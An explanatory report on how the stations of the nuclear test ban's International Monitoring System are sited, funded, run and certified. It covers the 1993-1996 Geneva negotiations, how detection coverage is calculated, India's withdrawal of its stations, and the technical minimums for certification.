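# How the stations of the nuclear test ban monitoring system are sited, certified and run by host states

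## What the monitoring system is and who is responsible for a station

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, whether for weapons or any other purpose. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later. To make tests hard to hide, the treaty provides for a worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System (IMS). The full network will have 321 stations, which record tremors in the ground, sound in the sea, very low-frequency sound in the air and radioactivity, and 16 laboratories, which analyse radioactive samples. Eighty-nine states host these facilities or are responsible for them.

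The treaty also provides for an organization in Vienna, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), to supervise the network. Because the treaty is not in force, the organization does not yet legally exist. A Preparatory Commission (the Commission), made up of the states that have signed the treaty, has stood in for it since November 1996. The Commission's staff, the Provisional Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat), builds the network and runs it provisionally. Both already publish under the CTBTO name.

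### Why the treaty is not in force

CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) contains the full text of the treaty, its Protocol and the resolution that created the Commission. Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after the last of 44 named states has ratified it, so any one of them can delay it for everybody. The 44, listed in Annex 2, are the states that belonged to the Conference on Disarmament (the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty), took part in its 1996 session, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors.

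Ratifications by other states do not change this. On 7 July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify. CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) described this as completing the Pacific. The news site Matangi Tonga counted 188 signatories and nine ratifications still missing from Annex 2. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but promised to remain part of the monitoring network, Reuters reported.

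### What the stations detect

CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* outlines the four technologies the network uses. Each station has a code, such as PS15 or IS54, made of letters for its type and a number.

Seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground and are the main means of detecting an underground test. The system is to have 50 primary stations (PS), which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations (AS), which send data on request from Vienna.

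Hydroacoustic stations (HA) pick up the sound of an underwater explosion as it travels through the ocean. Six of the 11 use hydrophones, which are underwater microphones. The other five, known as T-phase stations, are seismic stations on land that register ocean sound after it has passed into the ground.

The 60 infrasound stations (IS) listen for sound waves too low for human hearing, which an explosion in the atmosphere produces.

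The system is to have 80 radionuclide stations (RN), which sample the air for radioactive particles from an atmospheric explosion or from an underground or underwater one that has leaked. Forty of them must also be able to measure radioactive noble gases when the treaty enters into force. A large chemical explosion shakes the ground and the air much as a nuclear one does, so the radionuclide stations, supported by laboratories (RL), are the ones that can provide proof that an explosion was nuclear.

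Several kinds of station often record the same event. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017.

### From a sensor to the states

At a primary seismic station such as PS15, at Dimbokro in Côte d'Ivoire, a seismometer converts ground motion into an electrical signal, and a digitizer converts the signal into numbers. The station's equipment adds a digital signature so that staff in Vienna can check that the data are authentic, and the equipment enclosures have devices that detect tampering. A computer at the station then sends the data using the "standard station interface", software that the Secretariat maintains.

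From there the reading travels over the Global Communications Infrastructure, a closed network of satellite, cellular, internet and land links. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the network carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day in 2025. It was available 96.6 per cent of the time and missed its target of 99.5 per cent mostly because of long power cuts and maintenance at some sites.

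A host state may send a station's data to Vienna either directly or through its National Data Centre, the state's own centre for monitoring data. Paragraph 7 of Part I of the Protocol allows a primary station to transmit "directly or through a national data centre", and paragraph 8 allows the same for auxiliary stations. Eight signatories also manage their own section of the communications network, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025).

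The data go to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, which is part of the Secretariat. Its software detects signals in each station's data and groups signals from different stations into probable events, each with an estimated time and place. Analysts then review and correct the list by hand and issue it as the Reviewed Event Bulletin. In 2025 the Commission's technical working group approved a new starting list for the analysts, produced by NET-VISA, a program that uses Bayesian statistics to group signals into events. The IDC also applies agreed screening criteria to flag events that look like earthquakes or other non-nuclear phenomena.

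The IDC does not declare that a given event was a nuclear test. Under paragraph 18 of Part I, its products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and states make those judgements. According to the US government's article-by-article analysis of the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists posted as *Article IV*, the Secretariat has no power to state any conclusion about whether a state has complied.

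In the last step, the IDC makes the raw data and its own products available to all member states, whose access under paragraph 14(f) of Article IV is to be "equal, open, convenient and timely". If a state lacks the experts to interpret the data, paragraph 20(c) of Part I will entitle it to free technical help from the IDC, though the resulting analysis counts as that state's own product.

### Who owns, runs and pays for a station

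Paragraph 17 of Article IV places the system as a whole "under the authority of the Technical Secretariat", but requires all its facilities to be "owned and operated by the States hosting or otherwise taking responsibility for them". The words "otherwise taking responsibility" cover places such as Antarctica, where the United States is responsible for the stations at its Palmer research base.

Ownership brings duties once the treaty is in force. The host must set up the necessary facilities and communications (paragraph 3(a)), provide the data (3(b)) and refrain from interfering with the verification system (6). Under paragraph 4 of Part I, it must also give the Secretariat "authority to access a monitoring facility" to check equipment and communication links, and must agree to change equipment or procedures that do not meet the requirements. Paragraphs 6 and 7 of Article IV preserve the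 host's right to protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty.

Neither Article IV nor Part I mentions station operators. In practice, a local institute, agency or company looks after a station from day to day under contract to the Commission. One of the larger operators, the Wilson Alaska Technical Center at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, runs 22 stations. Operators keep the equipment running, help calibrate it each year and repair it on site, often with remote advice from Secretariat engineers.

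The Secretariat's task is to "supervise, coordinate and ensure the operation" of the network (paragraph 14(c)). It certifies stations, gives technical assistance to states that need it (14(j)) and reports on how the whole system performs (14(l)). The IDC monitors the condition of each station and must immediately notify those responsible when performance drops below the agreed level (Part I, paragraph 23).

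"Ensure" is a strong verb for a body with so little power over the sites. The Secretariat cannot take over a failing station or move it to another country on its own authority. Under paragraph 24, any change to a station's location or to the state responsible for it needs the agreement of the states directly affected. Even a temporary arrangement after a breakdown needs their agreement, and it can last at most a year, renewable for one more (paragraph 26). A host that wants its station to work will get a good deal of help, but these paragraphs give the Secretariat no way to bypass a host that does not.

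The treaty is more exact about funding, and it treats auxiliary seismic stations differently from all the others. In the table below, "the Organization" currently means the Commission, which follows the treaty's funding rules under paragraph 5(c) of its founding resolution.

| Cost | Primary seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide stations (Art. IV, para. 19) | Auxiliary seismic stations (Art. IV, para. 20) |
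| --- | --- | --- |
| Building a new station | The Organization, unless the state chooses to pay | The Organization, if no suitable station exists and the state does not pay |
| Upgrading to the required standard | The Organization, unless the state chooses to pay | The Organization, unless the state chooses to pay |
| Operation, maintenance and physical security | The Organization | The host state |
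| Authenticating data and sending them to Vienna | The Organization | The Organization |

The laboratories work under contract for fees (Part I, paragraph 11). A state that itself pays to build or upgrade a station can deduct the cost from its yearly contributions, by up to half of the contribution each year, and can spread the deduction over several years (Article IV, paragraph 22).

Under paragraph 19, the Organization pays for a station only "to the extent" that the state and the Organization have agreed that the station will provide data to the IDC. This condition applies even after entry into force.

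### Sending data before the treaty is in force

All the duties above bind "States Parties" or depend on the treaty's institutions and procedures, and there are no States Parties until the treaty enters into force. Article XIV has no clause for applying the treaty provisionally. In the meantime, the resolution of 19 November 1996, in which the signatories created the Commission, applies. Paragraph 14 instructs the Commission to supervise and coordinate the "provisional operation as necessary" of the IDC and the monitoring network, "pending their formal commissioning". It is unsettled whether this obliges a host to send its station's data today, and the wording supports reasonable arguments on both sides.

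The argument that a host does have the duty would run roughly as follows. To operate, even provisionally, a monitoring network must deliver data, since without them the IDC has nothing to process. The signatories wrote this mandate and make up the Commission's membership, so a signatory that withholds data obstructs a job it helped to assign. The mandate also has a deadline, because Article IV, paragraph 1, requires the verification system to be capable of doing its work on the day the treaty enters into force, and under paragraph 13 of the resolution, the Commission must prepare for that day. Nobody can establish that a station is ready without running it for a long time and examining the data it sends.

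But all of these instructions are addressed to the Commission, and none to a host state. By contrast, paragraph 5(a) of the resolution obliges all signatories to fund the Commission each year, and under 5(b) a state that has not paid in full within 365 days of a request loses its vote. The resolution contains no similar obligation to supply data and no penalty for withholding them. It also doesn't define "as necessary" or specify who decides what is necessary. Its appendix lists "developing procedures and a formal basis for the provisional operation" of the network among the jobs the Commission might have to do, which suggests that the resolution does not itself provide that basis.

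Two further points support the reply. According to the US analysis that FAS posted, not every station has to be working when the treaty enters into force. If that is right, it is hard to call any single station's data indispensable to the preparations. Also, no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force, so a host that sends data now accepts part of the scrutiny without all the rights that should come with it.

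On the wording alone, the argument against a general duty seems stronger. The resolution gives the Commission a mandate to run the network, so the Commission may properly ask hosts for data, but the mandate does not oblige them to provide it. Even if a duty did exist, nobody could enforce it yet, because the two bodies that could respond to a breach under the treaty, the Conference and the Executive Council, will not exist until the treaty enters into force. However, a host can take on the duty by a separate agreement.

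### Facility agreements

A facility agreement is a legal agreement between the Commission and a host state about work at that state's stations. Paragraphs 4 and 5 of Part I foresee such agreements, and paragraph 7 of the 1996 resolution authorizes the Commission to conclude them. Côte d'Ivoire signed one on 19 March 2026 for its two stations at Dimbokro. According to the announcement (CTBTO, 2026), these agreements cover the establishment, testing, provisional operation, maintenance and security of stations, coordination with national authorities, help with importing equipment, and the transmission of data to the IDC. If an agreement in force commits the host to transmit data, the host's obligation no longer depends on how the resolution is interpreted, though how firm it is depends on the agreement's terms.

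By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host states had signed an agreement or a similar arrangement, and 42 of these arrangements were in force, according to CTBTO's annual report. The other 47 hosts, more than half, had none in force. These counts may be slightly out of date, because they match those for July 2023 in the Secretariat's background document, even though an agreement with Indonesia entered into force in 2025.

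The agreements also recognize the Commission's privileges and immunities, including exemption from taxes and customs duties, and this probably matters more day to day. Stations depend on imported parts, and in 2025 the Secretariat made 350 deliveries to 63 host countries. If a replacement digitizer is held in customs until officials settle who owes duty on it, the station may send no data in the meantime, even if the host is willing to help. According to CTBTO's background document, prompt clearance and tax exemption make repairs quicker and cheaper.

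### How much of the network exists, and what it has cost

Certification is the Secretariat's formal finding that a station meets the Commission's technical requirements. At the end of 2025 the Secretariat had certified 293 of the 321 stations, as the figures in CTBTO's annual report show:

| Station type | Planned | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction | Contract under negotiation | Not started |
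| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| **Total** | **321** | **293** | **8** | **2** | **5** | **13** |

Of the 16 laboratories, 14 were certified to analyse particles and 5 to analyse noble gases. Noble gas measurement lags behind the rest of the network. The treaty requires 40 noble gas systems, of which the Secretariat and its partners had installed 32 and the Secretariat had certified 26.

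The Secretariat has certified at least one more station in 2026. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that it certified IS54, an infrasound station at Palmer Station in Antarctica, on 5 October. That makes 294 certified stations, or 308 of the 337 facilities when laboratories are included. Stations can send data before they are certified. CTBTO's *US nears IMS completion with Antarctic infrasound station* reported in April that IS54 was already transmitting to Vienna after its installation early in the year. The table does not show which stations are currently sending data, because a station that breaks down or stops transmitting can still count as certified.

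The Commission's budget for 2025 was $81.5 million plus €57.8 million. The Commission adds the two at a notional rate of one euro to one dollar to get the usual headline figure of $139.3 million. At the July 2025 exchange rate, the total would be closer to $149 million. The headline figure for 2026 is the same, with no allowance for inflation. Signatories pay according to an adjusted version of the United Nations scale, and lately they have paid more slowly. By the end of 2025 the Commission had collected 84.3 per cent of the dollar part of that year's contributions, compared with 95.4 per cent a year earlier.

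Since 1997 the Commission's budgets have totalled about $3.15 billion, converted at the July 2025 rate. Around 80 per cent went to verification, broadly defined to include the IDC and preparations for on-site inspections. The fund for installing and upgrading stations received $558 million, or about 18 per cent of the total. These sums exclude host states' own spending, including the cost of running auxiliary seismic stations.

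## Choosing the sites in Geneva, 1993 to 1996

Annex 1 to the treaty's Protocol lists the 337 facilities and, with a few exceptions, the state responsible for each. Diplomats and scientists drew up the list at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, in preliminary talks in 1993 and formal negotiations from January 1994 to August 1996. They had to settle what the network should be able to detect, how many stations that would take, and where to put them. Most of this work was technical and went fairly smoothly, but the nuclear powers and, near the end, India caused difficulties.

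### The seismologists' head start

Seismic monitoring was well ahead of the other technologies when the talks began, because a Group of Scientific Experts had been working on it since 1976. Johnson (2009) writes in *Unfinished Business* that non-nuclear and non-aligned states insisted on setting up the group, partly to answer opponents of a test ban who claimed that a ban on underground tests could not be verified. Johnson reported on the negotiations from Geneva and later interviewed several of the ambassadors.

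The group ran three technical trials of an international seismic network. The last, GSETT-3, began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, according to the Norwegian seismic research institute NORSAR (1996). The negotiators therefore had a working prototype while they argued about the permanent network. The United States also had an experimental data centre in Virginia, which became the model for the IDC. Peter Marshall, a British government seismologist who had belonged to the group from the start, was the main coordinator of the network's design. Johnson gives him much of the credit for keeping disagreements technical.

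### From seven technologies to four

In 1993 the negotiators picked seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide monitoring for closer consideration, according to *The CTBT Hydroacoustic Network at 25 years* by Lawrence, Haralabus and colleagues. Johnson reports that in 1994 the working group on verification was still comparing these four technologies with three others: satellites, optical sensors on the ground, and ground-based detectors of the electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that a nuclear explosion gives off.

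Before the experts could design the network, they needed to know how small an explosion it had to detect. They worked out six options, four for an explosion of 1 kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and the other two for 5 kilotons and 100 tonnes. The negotiators chose 1 kiloton. Some delegations feared that the nuclear powers would treat this as permission to test below that size. Marshall replied that it was a baseline for designing an affordable network, not a threshold in the ban. The scientists expected the technologies together to detect much smaller explosions in practice.

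China held out longest over the choice of technologies. With Pakistan's support, it opposed an infrasound network and wanted internationally funded satellites and about 60 electromagnetic pulse sensors. It argued that both were essential for detecting explosions at high altitude or in space. Most delegations considered a dedicated satellite system far too expensive and thought that states could supply data from satellites they already had. The pulse sensors attracted more interest, but lightning also produces electromagnetic pulses, and other experts doubted that China's proposed software could tell lightning from a nuclear explosion. When China gave up on satellites, it and Pakistan dropped their objection to infrasound. The monitoring system therefore has no sensors of its own in space.

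Russia wanted fewer radionuclide stations than any of Marshall's options included. It proposed instead three specially equipped aircraft, which would fly to the scene after other sensors detected something suspicious. Russia argued that violations would be rare, so it made little sense to pay for a full ground network forever. Other delegations worried about who would own, equip and fly the aircraft, and how soon they could get there. Russia later gave up the idea as part of a bargain over seismic stations near the test sites.

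### How to calculate coverage

A seismic station detects an explosion if the signal stands out clearly enough from the background noise at the site, which comes from wind, ocean waves, traffic and so on. The signal weakens on its way, so an explosion may be obvious at one station and invisible at another. Seismologists can do the sum in magnitude units, where one unit means a tenfold change in amplitude:

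margin = event magnitude − loss over distance − station noise − required excess of signal over noise

Signals scatter around their expected strength because the rock varies from path to path, so the margin gives only a probability of detection. If the scatter is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that probability is Φ(margin/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of zero gives 50 per cent. If σ is 0.3, an illustrative value, a station needs a margin of about 0.38 units to reach 90 per cent, which means a signal about 2.4 times the minimum.

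Planners can improve the margin by choosing a quiet site or by building an array, a group of sensors whose recordings a computer adds together. The signals add up while random noise partly cancels, so *n* sensors ideally reduce the noise by a factor of √*n*. An array of 25 sensors would gain a factor of five, or 0.7 magnitude units. The March 1995 design for the primary network had arrays at about 30 of its roughly 50 sites.

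A single detection usually isn't enough to locate an event. Even for an explosion near the surface, analysts must solve for latitude, longitude and time, so they need three arrival times, or fewer if an array also supplies a direction. Coverage calculations therefore commonly require at least three stations to detect an event.

Suppose that each station in range detects a given explosion with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With three stations, all of them must detect it, and the chance of that is 0.9³ = 0.729, or about 73 per cent. With four, one may miss it, and the chance rises to 0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.948, or about 95 per cent. The last column of the table also assumes that each station is off the air 5 per cent of the time, which lowers its chance of detecting the explosion to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

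| Stations in range | Chance of at least three detections | With each station off the air 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 4 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% |

So the harm from losing a station depends heavily on how many others are in range. If a host switches off one of four stations, the chance of at least three detections falls from 95 to 73 per cent. If it switches off one of five, the chance falls only from 99 to 95 per cent.

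Analysts make a map by repeating this calculation for a grid of points across the globe. At each point they raise the magnitude until the chance of three detections reaches a chosen level, often 90 per cent. They then draw contours through points with equal results, so the map shows the smallest event that the network would reliably detect in each place. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a US technical review, also states the network's capabilities as detection thresholds. Converting a magnitude into kilotons takes a further step, because the same explosion causes stronger shaking in hard rock than in loose ground, and much weaker shaking if it is set off in a large cavity.

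The worked example leaves out differences in noise and distance between stations, which a full calculation accounts for by giving each station its own probability. Station failures are also not independent, because a large earthquake elsewhere can drown out the signal at every station at once. If that happened 5 per cent of the time, no number of stations could raise the success rate above 95 per cent. Three stations that all lie to the north of an event will also locate it badly, even if each detects it perfectly. After detecting and locating an event, analysts still have to work out whether it was an earthquake.

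The other technologies need different models. *The Hydroacoustic Component of an International Monitoring System* (Schrodt, Russell and colleagues, 1995) lists the number and position of the sensors and the blockage of sound among the factors that matter in monitoring the oceans. A radionuclide station can detect an explosion only if the wind brings the debris to it, so experts from two delegations modelled how radioactive material would spread under different geographical and weather conditions.

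### Why 50, 120, 60 and 80

The experts had agreed on a specific list of 50 primary seismic stations by the end of August 1995, according to NORSAR's *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network* (1995). The primary stations do the detecting, and they are expensive because they provide data continuously. Johnson says the negotiators wanted a number that would give enough confidence at a reasonable cost. The choice of 50 was therefore a matter of judgement. They would presumably have needed more stations if they had chosen the 100-tonne target.

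The auxiliary stations help to locate and identify an event after the primary network has detected it. The goal was to narrow the location to less than 1,000 square kilometres, the largest area that the treaty allows for an on-site inspection. The selection rules favoured regions with large mining blasts or many earthquakes, especially earthquakes that resemble explosions, and places where the primary stations left gaps in directional coverage. They also favoured stations that already existed or needed little new investment.

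Some experts thought up to 100 auxiliary stations would be enough, and others wanted between 100 and 150. A planning group drew up networks of 75, 100, 130 and 150 stations, and a second group of experts simulated how well each would locate events. To check for gaps in direction, the experts used an "octant" measure, which is essentially a count of how many of the eight compass sectors around an event contain a station, and they regarded five or more as good.

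With 100 stations, the location error was about 1,000 square kilometres or less in the interior of every large landmass except Antarctica, but larger near many coasts and at sea. The octant count was between four and five. With 130, nearly all land met the goal and the average count rose above five. Increasing the number to 150 brought only marginal gains, which NORSAR thought might not be worth the cost. NORSAR also warned that the simulations were generally optimistic, partly because they assumed a fully calibrated network.

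The final list has 120 stations, a number between those in the two designs the planners proposed. The planners had suggested that the hydroacoustic network might make some island stations in the larger design unnecessary, which may partly explain why the final list is shorter than that design.

An early majority favoured a network of around 60 infrasound stations, each with three or more sensors. If 60 stations were spaced evenly over the Earth, each would cover about 8.5 million square kilometres, and no explosion would be more than about 1,800 kilometres from the nearest station. Because stations have to be built on land, the actual gaps over the oceans are wider.

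The radionuclide experts compared networks of 50, 75 and 100 stations for detecting barium-140, a product of nuclear fission that travels on airborne particles. According to Johnson, they aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 1-kiloton explosion within 14 days, although later technical literature usually gives 10 days. They recommended 70 to 80 stations and 5 to 10 laboratories. The negotiators settled on 80 stations, the most the experts had recommended, and 16 laboratories, six more than the recommended maximum.

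Only China's experts opposed equipment for detecting noble gases. The others argued that these gases can leak from underground explosions, even ones in a cavity that muffles the seismic signal. China replied that the equipment would add a lot to the cost and would help with underground or underwater tests only if it was very close to them. It wanted to postpone the question. In the final bargaining, China accepted noble gas equipment at 40 of the 80 stations, but it complained in a statement in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1996) that the text included noble gas monitoring "arbitrarily", without enough technical assessment or a technical consensus.

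### The hydroacoustic compromise

The negotiators first decided that the ocean network should locate explosions as well as distinguish them from other events, and that it should cover every ocean except the Arctic. They later cut its cost twice. They also had to choose between hydrophones on cables and free-standing buoys. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1995) notes that Germany submitted a paper on buoys that research ships would set out and recover. The buoys under discussion would have sent only periodic summaries of events, while cabled hydrophones send the full recording in real time. The negotiators chose cables, which cost more up front but less to run.

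According to Lawrence and colleagues, the first proposed network had 20 cabled stations, which the negotiators considered too expensive. Johnson instead reports early enthusiasm for 16 stations: four each for the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific oceans, one south of Africa and three auxiliaries. Since states brought their own designs, the two accounts may describe different proposals.

The next proposal had 11 cabled stations, at roughly the locations now in the treaty. The full meeting accepted 11 stations but told the working team to reduce the cost again. The team kept the number but changed the equipment, so that six stations would have hydrophones and the other five would be T-phase stations on land.

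A hydrophone hangs at roughly the depth where the ocean channels sound over very long distances, while a T-phase station detects only the signal that reaches it through the slope of an island. CTBTO's *Hydroacoustic monitoring* describes T-phase stations as less effective but considerably simpler and cheaper to build. They also have no seabed equipment to repair.

T-phase stations saved money, but Lawrence and colleagues report that the stations are much noisier than hydrophone stations and give less certain estimates of a sound's direction. Analysts can associate a T-phase signal with an event, but they do not use its arrival time or direction to locate the event. T-phase stations also miss most of the waterborne signals that hydrophone stations pick up.

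The T-phase stations also record less detail than the hydrophone stations. They take 100 samples a second, so they cannot capture sound above 50 hertz. The hydrophone stations take 250 samples a second and capture sound up to 100 hertz, a range that covers the "bubble pulse", the pulsing of the gas bubble from an underwater explosion.

The ocean network therefore has effectively six stations for locating explosions, out of 11. This is a serious loss because its designers decided at the outset that the network should locate events, although seismic stations elsewhere can make up for some of it.

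### Existing stations, willing hosts and test sites

The preference for existing stations influenced the choice of sites as much as any calculation did. Of the 130 auxiliary candidates that NORSAR listed in November 1995, 90 were existing digital stations, 11 were older analogue ones, and 29 were new or still planned. Using existing stations saved money, but it also meant that the network would largely be located where seismologists had already built stations for other purposes.

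According to Johnson, some states disliked the expense of hosting or did not want a station near sensitive facilities, while others saw a chance to take part in international research. Peru submitted a paper on its prospects for participating, and Ukraine twice put forward its own infrasound stations. Johnson credits Marshall's careful management with resolving most of the concerns. By the end of the 1995 session the negotiators had substantially agreed on the locations of the seismic, radionuclide and hydroacoustic stations, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), though the auxiliary seismic list still needed work that December.

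In January 1996 Russia reopened the matter by asking for four more seismic and radionuclide stations close to the main test sites of the nuclear powers. It complained that the planned network would monitor its own site at Novaya Zemlya more closely than the American one in Nevada. A few months earlier France, the United States and Britain had committed to banning nuclear explosions of any size, and Russia now wanted to be confident that nobody could secretly test well below 1 kiloton at an existing site.

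Russia had a point on technical grounds. A country with a working test site has the shafts, instruments and staff to conduct a small test and hide it, so extra sensors are more useful there than in a random place. But China objected strongly, saying that the network already monitored its Lop Nur test site more closely than the global average and that verification had to treat all states equally.

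The United States negotiated a compromise. One seismic station moved from California to Nevada, and a station in Kazakhstan was to be upgraded and moved closer to the Chinese border. The second change brought a better sensor nearer to Lop Nur without requiring China's explicit agreement. In return, Russia gave up its aircraft proposal.

### India withdraws its stations

The planners' list of November 1995 included three candidate auxiliary stations in India, at New Delhi, Hyderabad and Shillong. All three were also in the smaller, 100-station design. By the end of June 1996 India had withdrawn from the network, though the immediate dispute was not about seismology.

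Britain had promoted the idea that the treaty should take effect only once the states hosting certain monitoring facilities had joined. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, put a version of this into his draft of 28 May 1996, which required every state with a primary seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory to join first. According to Johnson, Ramaker meant this requirement as a placeholder that would push delegations towards a compromise. Scientists warned that it would expose practical decisions about where to put stations to legal and political disputes. They were right, since a place on the station list could give a state a veto over the treaty.

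India called the nuclear powers' tactics coercive and threatened to withdraw its stations. On 20 June its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India could not sign the treaty in its present form. On 26 June India asked the Conference to delete every mention of monitoring facilities on its territory.

In August 1996, India's foreign minister told parliament that the entry-into-force formula "was suddenly introduced on 28 June", after India had already rejected the draft and withdrawn its stations (Gujral 1996, *Statement Re*). This is true of the final wording, since the list of 44 required states appeared in Ramaker's revised text of 28 June (Acronym Institute, *1996*). But the draft of 28 May already contained a condition that would have covered India as a host of monitoring stations.

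Johnson believes the May formula drove India out of a form of cooperation that might eventually have drawn it towards the treaty. The order of events supports this, since India made its threat in the dispute over entry into force. But India also had broader objections, as it wanted a commitment to nuclear disarmament by a fixed date and did not get one. It might have withdrawn its stations anyway, although refusing to sign did not make this inevitable, since Pakistan has not signed either and its stations are still in Annex 1.

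If India withdrew its stations to escape the condition, the withdrawal failed. It would have taken India off a list of host states, but the final list of 44 does not depend on hosting stations and includes India.

### Sites without a host and changes to the list

The negotiators left India's places unfilled. In the final Annex 1, entry 20 in the primary seismic list and entry 39 in the auxiliary list read "to be determined", with no state, location or station type. *Annex 1 to the Protocol*, part of the US analysis that FAS posted, explains that both were originally meant for India. The infrasound list also has an undetermined entry, and one of the 80 radionuclide stations has no coordinates. All four still count towards the planned total of 321.

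The negotiators assigned two other primary stations, numbers 26 and 38, to Niger and Saudi Arabia without giving coordinates, and left the exact sites for later.

The Commission can fill these gaps without going through the treaty's procedure for changing Annex 1. Statements at the signatories' meeting that created the Commission made clear that it would decide the location and type of the stations once meant for India, "whether they are in India or elsewhere". It would also decide the exact sites in Niger and Saudi Arabia.

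Moving a station that already has listed coordinates is harder. The 1995 draft of the treaty set out a procedure for technical changes that is now in Article VII, paragraph 8. The head of the Secretariat has up to 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council then makes a recommendation within a 90-day limit. If the Council recommends the change, the change takes effect unless a state party objects within another 90 days. If one does, the Conference of the States Parties decides. The states directly affected must also agree.

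Neither the Council nor the Conference exists yet, so nobody can use this procedure. The Commission still has to find out whether the listed sites are suitable, and its 1997 verification budget included money for site surveys, according to a CTBTO Preparatory Commission paper. If a survey shows that a site won't work, the Commission can agree with the host to build elsewhere, but a formal change to the coordinates in Annex 1 would presumably have to wait. The blank entries are easier to deal with. If India or another country offered a site for primary station 20, the Commission could accept it without reopening the treaty.

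## Certifying a station: Mina in Nevada and Palmer Station in Antarctica

Annex 1 gives little more than a type, a place and a responsible state for each station. Before a station officially becomes part of the monitoring system, the Secretariat must certify that it works well enough by standards the signatories set. In CTBTO's *Report of Working Group B to the Second Session* (1997), their technical body recommended specifications for seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide stations and said that operational manuals should include them. Only the first Conference of States Parties can approve the manuals, so they are still drafts, but the Secretariat already certifies stations against them.

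The Secretariat's instructions for certification, CTBTO's *Procedures for IMS station certification* (1999), are only four pages long. *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations* (September 2000), by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, explains the procedure more fully. They were engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and the paper describes the methods they used to get PS47, a seismic array at Mina, Nevada, through certification.

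### Finding the exact spot

Marty, who headed the CTBTO unit that looks after seismic and acoustic stations, writes in *The IMS Infrasound Network* (2019) that the host and the Commission usually start by negotiating a facility agreement. Ratifying one can take a long time, so hosts have often let the work start before ratification. Lately the agreement has more often had to come first, because the problems that delay the remaining stations tend to be political or legal.

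The host then proposes several sites, and the Secretariat assesses them in a site survey. The chosen site must be quiet, secure and possible to supply with power and communications. For an infrasound station, quiet mostly means sheltered from the wind, since each extra metre per second of wind raises the background noise by 5 to 7 decibels, and the best sites are in dense forest. At the end of the survey, the Secretariat approves the position of every sensor and the central building that collects their data.

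If the site is not at the coordinates listed in the treaty, the Commission must approve the change after an assessment of its effect on the network's coverage. Most infrasound stations are within a few tenths of a degree of their listed positions. But by June 2017, the sites of 11 had moved by more than 100 kilometres, two of them by about 1,500 kilometres, often because no suitable site was nearby.

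Some hosts don't have a good site. The Secretariat certified IS49, on the island of Tristan da Cunha, although it stands in a very windy place without vegetation and, Marty reports, adds very little to the network's ability to detect explosions. It also certified IS10 in Canada, which stands between two dams that constantly produce unwanted signals.

### Design, tender and construction

According to CTBTO, the Commission generally holds an international tender to choose a contractor to design and build the station, and reviews the work as it proceeds.

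A tender can be limited to suppliers from the host state. In February 2024 the Commission invited bids to upgrade PS34, a primary seismic station at Norilsk in Russia. According to CTBTO's *Design, Upgrade of Infrastructure and Support Services for IMS Primary Seismic Station* (2024), only Russian suppliers could bid. The Commission would score each technical proposal on ten criteria and open a bidder's price offer only if the proposal met the minimum on all ten. The technical score counted for 70 per cent of the total.

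The winning contractor would also need permits from the station operator, including rights to use the land, before starting work. So the contractor cannot enter the site without the operator's agreement, even though the Commission writes the specification, picks the contractor and pays.

France's Atomic Energy Commission built IS17 in Côte d'Ivoire and IS34 in Mongolia with national funds, in return for a deduction from France's contributions. CTBTO explained when it announced the two certificates that the deduction comes in the year after certification. A state that builds a station therefore gets nothing back until the station is certified.

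Many seismic stations already existed and needed only an upgrade. The same announcement covered nine of them. The ones in Ukraine and Kazakhstan had belonged to the Soviet system for detecting other countries' nuclear tests.

### The minimum requirements

In a 2017 presentation to measurement specialists, the CTBTO listed the main requirements from the draft manuals. The table leaves out radionuclide stations, which work differently and have their own requirements.

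| Requirement | Seismic | Hydrophone | T-phase | Infrasound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors | Seismometers in a vault or borehole; 11 in a new array | One hydrophone and two backups on each cable | Seismometer in a vault or borehole | Four pressure sensors: a triangle with sides of 1–3 km and one in the centre |
| Frequency band | 0.02–16 Hz | 1–100 Hz | 0.5–20 Hz | 0.02–4 Hz |
| Noise | Seismometer at least 10 dB below the quietest ground noise at the site | System at least 10 dB below a standard curve for a quiet deep ocean | Seismometer at least 10 dB below the quietest ground noise at the site | Sensor at least 18 dB below a reference level for quiet air |
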